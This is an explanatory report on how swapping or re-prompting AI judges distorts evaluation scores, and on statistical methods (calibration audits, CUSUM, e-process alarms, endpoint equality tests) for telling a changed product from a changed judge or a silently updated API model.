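Evaluators replace an AI judge when a better model appears or a provider withdraws the old one. If the two judges score the same saved outputs differently, the difference is measurement drift.

### From an output to a score

The evaluator's software sends the judge a prompt containing the grading instructions and the output to be graded. The judge usually writes a short explanation followed by a number or a label. A program called a parser extracts the number or label from the text, and the evaluator may then apply a threshold, such as counting 6 or more as a pass.

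Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that the result depends on each of these parts. In one of their experiments, two judges debated which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But whenever the parser could not read a judge's first verdict, the software recorded a vote for answer A. It did not count these cases, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

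Even the same model can behave differently as a judge when run through different software. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. When they repeated a prompt exactly, the judge gave the same rating 99.8% of the time through the API but only 68.4% through an agent harness. The harness sent fifty items per request and did not let the researchers set the temperature.

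When an AI judge's weights change under the same product name, its scoring scale can change too, because ordinary training does not ensure that a 6 from the new model means the same as a 6 from the old one. A fixed threshold of 6 may then become easier or harder to reach. Even two equally accurate judges may not be interchangeable, because they can make different mistakes.

### Origin, order and resolution

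Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge with a simple formula:

score = g(w·z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of an output on several criteria, w is the weight it gives each criterion, and b is a constant. The function g turns the total into a score that rises with the total. A new judge can have a different b, which shifts the origin of the scale, or a different w, which can change the order of the outputs. It can also have a different g, which loses resolution if it becomes nearly flat.

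Suppose a judge grades three research proposals on soundness and novelty, and the old judge simply averages the two.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Shifted origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.2 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5.4 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5.2 | 7 |

When the origin shifts, the new judge adds 1 to every score, and subtracting 1 recovers the old ones. In the changed-order column, the new judge gives soundness 80% of the weight. C falls from first place to last, and A and B, which used to tie, are now 1.8 points apart. When resolution is lost, the new judge gives every proposal a 7, although its written comments may still distinguish them.

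The average score rises by 1.0 when the origin shifts, falls by 0.4 when the order changes and rises by 0.7 when resolution is lost. An evaluator who looked only at the average would see three modest changes and might correct them all in the same way.

### Three replacements compared

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight judges, keeping exact copies of the weights so that the judges could not change during the study. The judges scored 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, for which human reviewers had rated soundness and identified flaws. The project, including later tests on other models and on code, used 14,882 judge calls.

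Of the 48 anchor proposals, 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary submissions. The table also gives results for a wider pool of other proposals. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
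| Change in average score, wider pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 SD | 1.00 to 3.92 SD | 0.73 to 0.24 SD |
| Rank agreement, old judge with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank agreement, old judge scoring twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Rank agreement, new judge scoring twice | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Main change | Origin | Order | Resolution |

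Qwen became more lenient by about the same amount on both sets of proposals. The old and new versions' rankings matched each other almost as closely as each version's own repeated rankings did, so most of the change was a shift in the zero point of its scoring scale.

It is unclear whether the new version of Gemma is stricter or more lenient than the old one on average. On the wider pool, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 SD more lenient to 0.26 SD stricter. The average change is small, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that human reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they rated highest. It also agreed with the reviewers' soundness ratings better than any of the other five judges (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35). A new judge can therefore agree with human reviewers much better than the old one and still produce scores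 that can't be compared with earlier ones.

Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. The parser read every answer, and the judge's explanations were specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked the model only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, but its scores no longer reflected those differences.

Changing the temperature did not help, but rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of the new judge's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old judge's 0.94. On 48 pieces of code, the new judge's scores did not collapse, although they were 0.79 SD more lenient than the old judge's. An evaluator therefore has to test a judge on the task it will grade, with the prompt it will use.

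The effect on selections is less certain. In the main results, 59% of the proposals in Mistral's top 30% changed, compared with 37% for Qwen and 39% for Gemma. A later analysis, which subtracts the turnover from scoring twice with the same judge, implies total turnover of about 34%, 38% and 52%, respectively. Because 86% of proposal pairs had tied scores under the new Mistral, the tie-breaking rule may explain much of the discrepancy.

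### Giving both judges the same facts

A newer judge might score proposals differently because its training data contained more relevant information, perhaps including the published papers. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this on 128 proposals by adding a list of neutral facts about each one. As a control, they also tried lists of general background that contained nothing specific to the proposal.

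| Gap between old and new judge | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No added facts | 0.32 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Facts about the proposal | 0.24 SD | 0.23 SD |
| General background | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD |

The relevant facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD on average, and the confidence interval includes zero. General background narrowed it more, which suggests that the added text mattered because of its form rather than its content.

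This result does not rule out a difference in knowledge, because the fact lists were deliberately neutral and touched on only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found. Lists of actual defects covered 29% of those flaws and seemed to narrow Qwen's gap, but a follow-up with Mistral found no benefit. That follow-up used only 33 proposals, and its interval is too wide to show whether the defect lists help. Zhang and Yang did not test evidence written by experts.

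### Calibrate, rescore or withhold

Each kind of change needs a different response. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge grades anything important. Scoring 48 anchors twice with each judge, for example, takes 192 calls. The anchors need to come from the same kind of work as the real outputs and include both good and bad examples. The evaluator then makes these checks in order:

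| Check | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The judges agree with each other less than each agrees with itself | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Has the origin shifted? | More than 10% of pass/fail decisions change | Calibrate the scores |

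The order check needs some judgment. Applied literally, it would also count Qwen as changing the order, because Qwen's agreement of 0.61 is below both 0.70 and 0.68. A small shortfall may not matter for tracking an average, but one as large as Gemma's probably does.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for resolution and pass/fail decisions only after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than DeepSeek V4 Flash. In both cases, the audit found no loss of resolution and recommended calibration. The trial did not include the order check, which GPT-5.5 would have failed.

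An audit can identify the kind of change without measuring its size accurately. The anchors overstated Gemma's shift but understated GPT-5.5's shift, which was 0.73 SD stricter on the wider pool. On that pool, 32.7% of pass/fail decisions changed, and calibrating with the anchors reduced this to 19.1%.

An evaluator calibrates the judges by having both grade the same outputs and fitting a formula that converts one scale to the other. The result depends heavily on which outputs they grade. For Qwen, a straight line fitted to 24 anchors turned a gap of 0.18 SD into one of 0.20 SD in the opposite direction, while lines fitted to 40 or more proposals drawn at random from the pool typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap. For Gemma, even lines fitted to 80 random proposals typically removed only a quarter of the average gap.

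ComBat's shift and rescaling, described earlier, can repair only a shifted origin or a uniform stretching of the scale. For a single measure, it amounts to

corrected = c + k × new, with k above zero

In the example with three proposals, setting c = −1 and k = 1 restores the old scores after the origin shifts. After the order changes, no values of c and k can move C back above A, because a rising straight line never changes the order. After resolution is lost, all three proposals get the same corrected score. If a few scores still differ, as with Mistral, ComBat would stretch them to match the old spread. The anchor scores would need stretching about threefold, which would magnify random errors as much as real differences. The corrected data would then look repaired because they would have the right average and spread.

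If the new judge ranks proposals differently from the old one, trends can be distorted too. If an AI system improved from writing proposals like the weakest third to writing proposals like the strongest third, the new Gemma judge would show a gain 1.23 SD larger (0.80 + 0.43) than the old judge would. Subtracting the average shift from every score would not remove that difference.

Rescoring avoids conversion altogether, provided the evaluator has saved the outputs. In the earlier example, an agent's misbehavior rate rose from 6% to 10%. Suppose the new judge regrades the transcripts of the first 1,000 runs and flags 95 of them instead of 60. If nothing else in the setup changed, 3.5 of the 4 points came from the judge. The evaluator pays for 1,000 more judge calls but does not have to run the agent again. (Detecting a change in the judge while monitoring is under way requires other methods,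 which the next section covers.)

### Edits to the judge's prompt

Editing a judge's prompt can change its scores as much as replacing the model. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Zhu had ChatGPT grade the same eight saved Gemini outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the original version, 8 with the next and 10 with the last. The judge marked all eight outputs as lacking a required three-part structure when it used the original prompt, but none when it used either later version.

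This extreme result comes from one judge and eight outputs, and it does not show which prompt was right. But an evaluator who made the same edits between two model releases could report a huge improvement. Zhu recommends keeping the judge's version fixed and never pooling scores across versions.

Edits that keep the meaning usually have smaller effects. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with two judges and 20 trials each. The preferred answer changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Across 25 judges, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the prompt lowered a judge's agreement with itself by 18 percentage points on 1-to-5 ratings, on top of the disagreement seen when the same prompt was repeated. For choices between two options, the loss was 3 to 6 points. Merging the five ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the loss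 on ratings from 18 points to 7, so a coarser scale is more stable but records less detail.

Safety judges usually receive a written policy that defines unsafe behavior. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote such a policy in ways that three human annotators agreed did not change its meaning. With four small judges, the rewrites changed 1.1% to 7.6% more verdicts than rerunning the original policy did. One of the most disruptive rewrites moved the exceptions to the beginning. With the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than rerunning the original did.

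When Weng and colleagues deliberately replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The judges were following their instructions, but in a series of safety scores this edit would look like a dramatic improvement in the AI system. The meaning-preserving edits matter less for an overall rate if they change verdicts in both directions, because those changes partly cancel. (The researchers also included far more ambiguous cases than usual, so ordinary test sets may show fewer changes.)

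### Other items in the same call

To save money, evaluators often ask a judge to grade many outputs in one prompt. The judge then sees the other outputs and its earlier verdicts as it grades each one. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether this affects the results by sorting the same 2,000 items into different random groups of 25.

In one example, a human grader marked a student's answer to a biology question correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when grading it alone. When grading the same answer in random groups, the model marked it partly correct in two groups and correct in a third.

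Regrouping changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and short student answers, across five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions after regrouping. Rating reviews by stars was an easier task, and regrouping changed fewer than 4% of decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars.

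A routine accuracy check would probably not reveal the problem. For the five smaller models, AUROC (how often positive items outrank negative ones) differed by at most 0.033 between grading items alone and in groups. But the share of items flagged could still shift sharply. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in groups. An evaluator who introduced grouping to cut costs could mistake that 18-point drop for better behavior.

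Much of the effect comes from the order of the other items and the position of the one being graded, but some comes from which items share the prompt. Shuffling each group and taking a majority vote therefore helps only partly. After nine shuffles, 52% to 60% of the changes between two groupings remained. Even the majority verdict from 15 random groups differed from the verdict on the item graded alone in 8% to 18% of cases. Neither grading in groups nor grading alone was consistently closer to the human labels, so an evaluator who switches from one to the other should regrade the old outputs.

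Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time. This need not cost much if the provider stores the shared instructions and charges less for reusing them. If the instructions are 2,000 tokens long and reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the instructions cost as much per item as 200 normal-price tokens, compared with 80 when 25 items are graded together at the normal price. The instructions must come before the item in the prompt, because providers can reuse only an identical beginning.

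## Alarms that tell a changed system from a changed judge

An evaluator who replaces a judge on purpose can compare the old and new versions before switching. But many companies have a judge grade their product's outputs continuously, and the judge's provider may update it without telling them. If the scores then fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. Here, the system under test is the whole deployed product, and the judge is part of the setup.

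*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes tracking such performance scores as the most widespread way to monitor applications built on language models. A team that does this needs an alarm that rarely goes off without cause and a way to tell whether to repair the product or the judge.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

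A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the evaluator runs it once. Running it again after each new result raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often repeated tests would find a difference between two equally good treatments.

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
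|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

If the tests were independent, 100 of them would produce at least one false alarm 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The real figure is lower because each test reuses all the earlier data, but it keeps rising as tests are added. The observed difference between two identical treatments, measured in standard errors, fluctuates randomly and eventually crosses any fixed threshold, such as 1.96.

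The false-positive rate depends on when the tests take place. In simulated surveys, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested for a nonexistent effect after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and falsely detected it about 35% of the time.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. Ten tests at about the 1% level give an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. This suits a clinical trial, where researchers can fix the number of tests in advance, but a team monitoring a product usually has no planned end date.

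### Cumulative sums

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence for a change as results arrive. This method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁) + log(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ))

Here p₀ is the probability of the latest result if nothing has changed, and p₁ is its probability after the change the evaluator wants to detect. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold.

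In the earlier example, an agent's misbehavior rate rose from 6% to 10%. A run with misbehavior adds log(0.10/0.06), or 0.51, to the total, and a clean run subtracts 0.04. The total tends to fall when the rate is 6% and rise when it is 10%. Before each new result, CUSUM resets a negative total to zero. Otherwise, months of good results could push the total far below zero, and it would have to climb all the way back after a change before the alarm could go off.

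CUSUM still produces false alarms eventually, so evaluators choose the threshold to make them suitably rare. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) states that if p₀ and p₁ are both known, no method with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay in detecting a change. But evaluators seldom know exactly how scores vary when nothing has changed, and a threshold based on a wrong guess can give far too many alarms or far too few.

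### Betting against "no change"

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the evaluator can check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain it as a betting game in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022). A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets everything they have on each new result, at odds that would let them break even on average if nothing had changed. The more money the gambler makes, the stronger the evidence of a change.

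A suitable bet on the agent multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.10/0.06 = 1.667 if the next run contains misbehavior and by 0.90/0.94 = 0.957 if it does not. At the old misbehavior rate of 6%, the average multiplier is 0.06 × 1.667 + 0.94 × 0.957 = 1, so the bet is fair.

| Run | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 |
| 1 | Clean | 0.957 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Misbehavior | 1.667 | 1.60 |
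| 3 | Clean | 0.957 | 1.53 |
| 4 | Misbehavior | 1.667 | 2.55 |

The alarm goes off when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. In a fair game, the gambler's expected wealth is never more than the 1 unit they started with, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. If the gambler stops at 20 and has probability P of ever reaching it, expected wealth is at least 20P. So 20P cannot exceed 1, and P cannot exceed 5%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the evaluator checks and however long the monitoring lasts.

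If the agent's rate really has risen to 10%, the gambler's wealth takes roughly 250 runs to reach 20. But the gambler tends to lose money while nothing changes. After 1,000 runs at the old rate, typical wealth is about 0.00004, so a rise to 10% at that point would take about 1,100 more runs to detect.

Shin and colleagues solve this with e-detectors, which start a new game at every step and combine the gamblers' wealth. The guarantee is weaker, since a threshold of 1/α ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. A threshold of 20 could allow a false alarm after 20 runs on average, so evaluators need a much higher threshold. Alternatively, the gambler can learn from past results and bet very little while the scores look normal.

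Protecting against false alarms makes real changes slower to detect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a trial of a reading app with up to 1,000 pupils per group and a check after every 10. When the app had no effect, repeated 5% tests gave a false alarm in 37.6% of trials and e-processes in about 2%. When the app raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, an e-process detected the gain by 200 pupils per group in 21% of trials, whereas a single test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%.

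### A separate alarm for the judge

An e-process that tracks a product's scores still can't distinguish a worse product from a stricter judge, so *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses two alarms.

The product alarm uses a cheap judge to grade every output and a stronger judge to grade a random sample, typically 30%. The stronger judge's grades correct the cheap judge's errors. Each combination of topic and quality criterion has its own e-process, which tests whether the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below normal on a scale from 0 to 1. In Li's tests, e-processes that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

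The anchor alarm uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with fixed human grades. After every fifth product output, for example, the software picks an anchor at random and has the stronger judge grade it again. It then puts the gap between judge and human on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's grade − human grade + 1)/2

The gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

Here g₀ is the average of g over all the anchors when monitoring begins, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. This bet makes money if the judge becomes stricter. A second gambler takes the opposite side and makes money if the judge becomes more lenient.

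Suppose the judge initially grades anchors 0.10 higher than people do, on average, so g₀ is 0.55. Later, it gives 0.50 to an anchor that people graded 0.75, so g is 0.375. With λ at 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.375), or 1.09. If the judge gives the next anchor 0.75 and people gave it 0.50, the multiplier is 0.96. One odd grade is therefore weak evidence, but the multipliers compound when a shift persists. If the judge has not changed, g averages 0.55 and the bet is fair. The betting scheme comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). It assumes that scores have fixed upper and lower limits, but nothing about the shape of their distribution.

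Running many e-processes at once makes a false alarm more likely, so Li raises the thresholds. Five criteria and two directions give ten anchor processes. For an overall false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the alarm threshold for each process is 10/0.1, or 100.

A change in the product cannot move the gap on the anchors, because the anchor texts and their human grades stay the same and the product's new outputs never enter the calculation. Only a change in the grading can move the gap, whether in the judge's weights, its prompt or the software around it. A stricter judge can set off both alarms.

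The verdict depends on which alarms go off and in what order. The guard window, W, is the number of further outputs the evaluator waits for after a product alarm before concluding that the product has changed.

| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | None |
| Silent | Goes off | Judge |
| Goes off | Goes off earlier, or at most W outputs later | Judge |
| Goes off | Silent, or goes off more than W outputs later | System |

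When only the product has changed, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most the anchor alarm's false-alarm rate. There is no similar limit on the chance of blaming the product for a change in the judge. That error occurs whenever the product alarm goes off more than W outputs before the anchor alarm.

### Li's experiments

Li tested the method on two human-graded datasets of 1,498 items each. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, graded on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries, graded on four. Li used saved judge grades to simulate streams of 1,200 outputs with a change at output 300, and ran 60 streams for each condition.

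The first judge change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised average grades by 0.02 to 0.07 on most criteria. Detection depended heavily on how many anchors there were and how often the judge graded one.

| Anchors | One anchor graded every | Judge change detected, HelpSteer2 | Judge change detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 outputs | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 outputs | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
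| 200 | 5 outputs | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With the largest anchor set, the median delay was 498 outputs on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. Another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97% for HelpSteer2, which suggests that two alarms went off before the change and that the true number of detections may be 58 of 60. All 60 streams reuse the same grades from two judges, so they show how reliably the method detects this particular replacement. Other replacements may be harder to detect.

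The rule never misclassified this judge change as a product change, but it could hardly have done so, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. Li therefore ran a harder test with the same judge model, telling it to give the top grade only to flawless work and to choose the lower grade when unsure between two. Average grades fell by as much as 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the product alarm. In half of the 120 streams for each dataset, the product got worse at the same time.

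| Guard window | Judge change blamed on the product, HelpSteer2 | Judge change blamed on the product, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Results were better on TL;DR because the stricter prompt lowered grades more there, so the anchor alarm went off sooner (after a median of 205 outputs, compared with 370).

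When only the product got worse, the method correctly attributed the decline to the product in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 of 60 TL;DR streams. It wrongly attributed the decline to the judge in two streams from each dataset and missed it in the rest. It detected almost no declines on the verbosity and complexity criteria, where the cheap judge's grades were unreliable. A verdict of "none" is therefore weak evidence that the product is unchanged.

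Li also applied two older methods to the same anchor grades. One, which Li describes as the industry default, was a z-test on a rolling window of recent grades, repeated at the 5% level after every new grade. It gave false alarms in 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the e-processes. Both are much higher than Pocock's 37% for 100 tests. One likely reason is that a rolling window discards old data, so tests far apart in time share no data and behave like independent tests.

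The other method was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM. Li set its threshold using 60 additional streams in which nothing changed. The method kept false alarms to 8% and 3% but detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of HelpSteer2 streams and 40% of TL;DR streams.

### When the anchor alarm is too slow

Grading anchors too rarely can be worse than missing a change, because the method may report the change but attribute it to the wrong cause. Li used a guard window of 50 outputs and simulated a judge whose grades suddenly dropped by about 0.25.

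| | 200 anchors, one every 5 outputs | 50 anchors, one every 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay of the anchor alarm, HelpSteer2 | 120 outputs | 420 outputs |
| Median delay of the anchor alarm, TL;DR | 140 outputs | 440 outputs |
| Judge change blamed on the product, HelpSteer2 | 0 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Judge change blamed on the product, TL;DR | 5 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The product alarm uses the same judge's grades, so the lower grades looked like a worse product. With few anchors, the product alarm went off about 300 outputs before the anchor alarm, so the guard window closed long before the anchors showed that the judge had changed. A company that trusted the verdict might have rolled back a healthy update.

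This error becomes more likely when the stronger judge grades more of the product's outputs, because that speeds up the product alarm but not the anchor alarm. In the HelpSteer2 test with the stricter prompt, the share of judge changes blamed on the product rose from 3% with the sparsest sampling to 33% when the stronger judge graded 30% of outputs. An evaluator who speeds up the product alarm therefore also needs to grade anchors more often or widen the guard window.

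Anchors are a modest part of the cost. If grading every output with the stronger judge costs 1, the cheap judge costs 0.125, the 30% sample costs 0.30, and grading an anchor every five outputs costs 0.20. Li puts the actual total at about 0.64. At the prices Li used, that is about $1,000 per million outputs, compared with $1,560 for using the stronger judge on everything, excluding the initial human grading of the anchors. A version costing 0.21 missed most of the product's declines.

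The main drawback of a wider guard window is delay. With W at 300, the evaluator must wait for 300 more outputs after a product alarm before concluding that the product changed. A busy chatbot may produce that many in minutes, but a safety test that runs a few dozen long agent tasks a week would take months. The evaluator could instead pause such a test when the product alarm goes off and have the judge grade all the anchors at once.

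### Simultaneous changes and imperfect baselines

The rule is designed to return "judge" when the judge and the product change together. In the test with the stricter prompt and the widest guard window, it did so in 53 of 60 such HelpSteer2 streams and all 60 TL;DR streams. Li counts these verdicts as correct because grades from a changed judge cannot support a conclusion about the product. But the product had also declined, so a company that fixed only the judge would have left users with a worse product. After a "judge" verdict, the evaluator should have one judge version grade saved outputs from before and after the alarm.

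The evaluator must also reset the monitor. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) notes that evaluators may need to suspend and rebuild old calibration guarantees after an alarm. In Li's method, the new judge needs a new g₀ and new normal levels for the product's scores. Otherwise, the product alarm would keep comparing the new judge's grades with the old judge's.

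The anchor alarm may give more false alarms in practice than in the simulations. In the simulations, an unchanged judge always repeated its saved grade for each anchor, so g₀ was exact. A real judge can give the same text different grades on different occasions, so a g₀ calculated from one round of grading has some random error. That error gives one of the gamblers a slight advantage, which could set off a false alarm if monitoring continues long enough. Grading the anchors several times at the start would reduce the error, and an allowance like the product alarm's 0.05 would protect against the rest.

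Some judge changes barely move the average gap. Of the three kinds that Zhang and Yang describe, a shifted origin is the easiest to detect from the average. When a judge becomes stricter on weak outputs and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma did, the two shifts can largely cancel out. Separate e-processes for weak and strong anchors would detect such a change, but doubling the number of processes would raise the threshold from 100 to 200. Li's anchor processes also combine all topics, so they are less sensitive to a judge that has changed only how it grades one topic, such as computer code.

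### Anchors that no longer resemble the outputs

Fixed anchors show whether the judge still grades old material in the same way. They do not show whether it grades new material well. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, point out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people simply because the conversations it grades have changed. (They call this "judge drift", although the judge itself stays the same.)

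Suppose an update makes a customer service bot write much longer replies, and the judge overrates long replies. The scores rise, but the gap on the old, shorter anchors stays the same. The evaluator would correctly conclude that the judge had not changed, but might then mistake the higher scores for an improvement in the service.

Detecting this requires people to grade current outputs. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people grade a fresh sample of about 300 explanations each week, with extra weight on newly added titles. The developers compare the judge's agreement with people to the raters' agreement with one another, so a week of hard cases doesn't count against the judge. During a large online experiment, the judge's agreement stayed within the human range every week.

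Monitoring needs anchors as well as fresh samples, because a growing gap between the judge's grades and human grades on fresh samples could come from the judge or from the outputs. If the gap also grows on the anchors, the judge has probably changed. If it grows only on the fresh samples, the judge may be grading unfamiliar material badly, or the human raters may have changed their standards. Having people regrade some old anchors without seeing the original grades would test the second explanation.

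Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically as standards change. A new set has its own average gap, so the evaluator should have the same judge version grade both sets before retiring the old one. Kleinkop and colleagues instead revise the judge's prompt when the judge's agreement with people declines. The revisions restored agreement in their experiments, but scores from before and after a revision are not directly comparable.

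Zhou and colleagues offer a way to detect changes in the outputs before the anchors become badly outdated. Their monitor compares each new text with a sample collected at the start, bets on what has changed, and revises its bets as more texts arrive. In one version, a language model proposes the differences to bet on, in plain words. On three real datasets, including notes from an AI system that documents medical visits, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than monitors that tracked a fixed measure, at the same false-alarm rate. An initial sample of 30 texts was enough to control false alarms. These alarms cannot show whether quality has changed, but evaluators can use them to decide when to collect new human grades.

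## Detecting unannounced changes behind an API

The model behind a monitored product and the judge often run on another company's servers. An outside evaluator can't inspect either one, but can send the same prompts on different dates and check whether the answers have changed. The system being tested is an endpoint, which is a named model as one provider serves it, including the weights, the system prompt, and the hardware and software that run the model.

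### What a model name leaves open

The evaluator sees only the returned text, any data the provider attaches to it, and the public documentation. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a provider can change the weights, system prompt, safety filters, sampling settings or hardware without changing the model's name. The provider can also route requests to different configurations by user, region or time.

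Some model names are meant to point to different versions over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Dated names are supposed to stay with one version of a model, but the way that version is run can still change. For example, a host may run it at lower numerical precision to save money. Of seven hosting companies the paper examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model. None of nine model developers gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering through the API was the one described in its safety report.

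OpenAI has attached a code called "system_fingerprint" to some answers, which it says identifies the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six model names over two months in 2026, always using the same prompt, settings and account. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1, requested without a version date, returned 223. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so a new code does not prove that the model's behavior changed. OpenAI's newer API omits the code.

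### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. In the main experiments, a model continued 25 short Wikipedia extracts at temperature 1, writing up to 50 tokens for each continuation. The test needs about ten continuations per extract from the API and about ten from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the weights or the same API at an earlier date.

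The test compares continuations of the same extract position by position and calculates

D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

W₁ and W₂ are the average shares of matching positions within each sample, and B is the average share between the samples. If continuations match at 24% of positions within each sample but 20% between samples, D is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.20, or 0.08. If nothing has changed, D should be close to zero.

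To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the two samples together and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original D, the test reports a difference. The test had a median power of 77.4% against reduced precision and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as AI-generated), but was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

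In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 whose answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) instead compare simple properties of the text, such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They asked models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. For each property, they compared old and new texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the old texts and 45% of the new ones have fewer than 200 words, the gap at that length is 0.15.

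The evaluator again concludes that there is a difference when the p-value is below 5%, or below a stricter threshold when testing several properties. With 11,000 texts per sample, a gap of about 0.018 is enough to meet the 5% threshold. At that sample size, comparing word counts alone distinguished 97% of pairs of text collections when the share written by a second model differed by 3 percentage points. It distinguished none when the share differed by 2 points, because a 2-point difference can create a gap of at most about 0.02.

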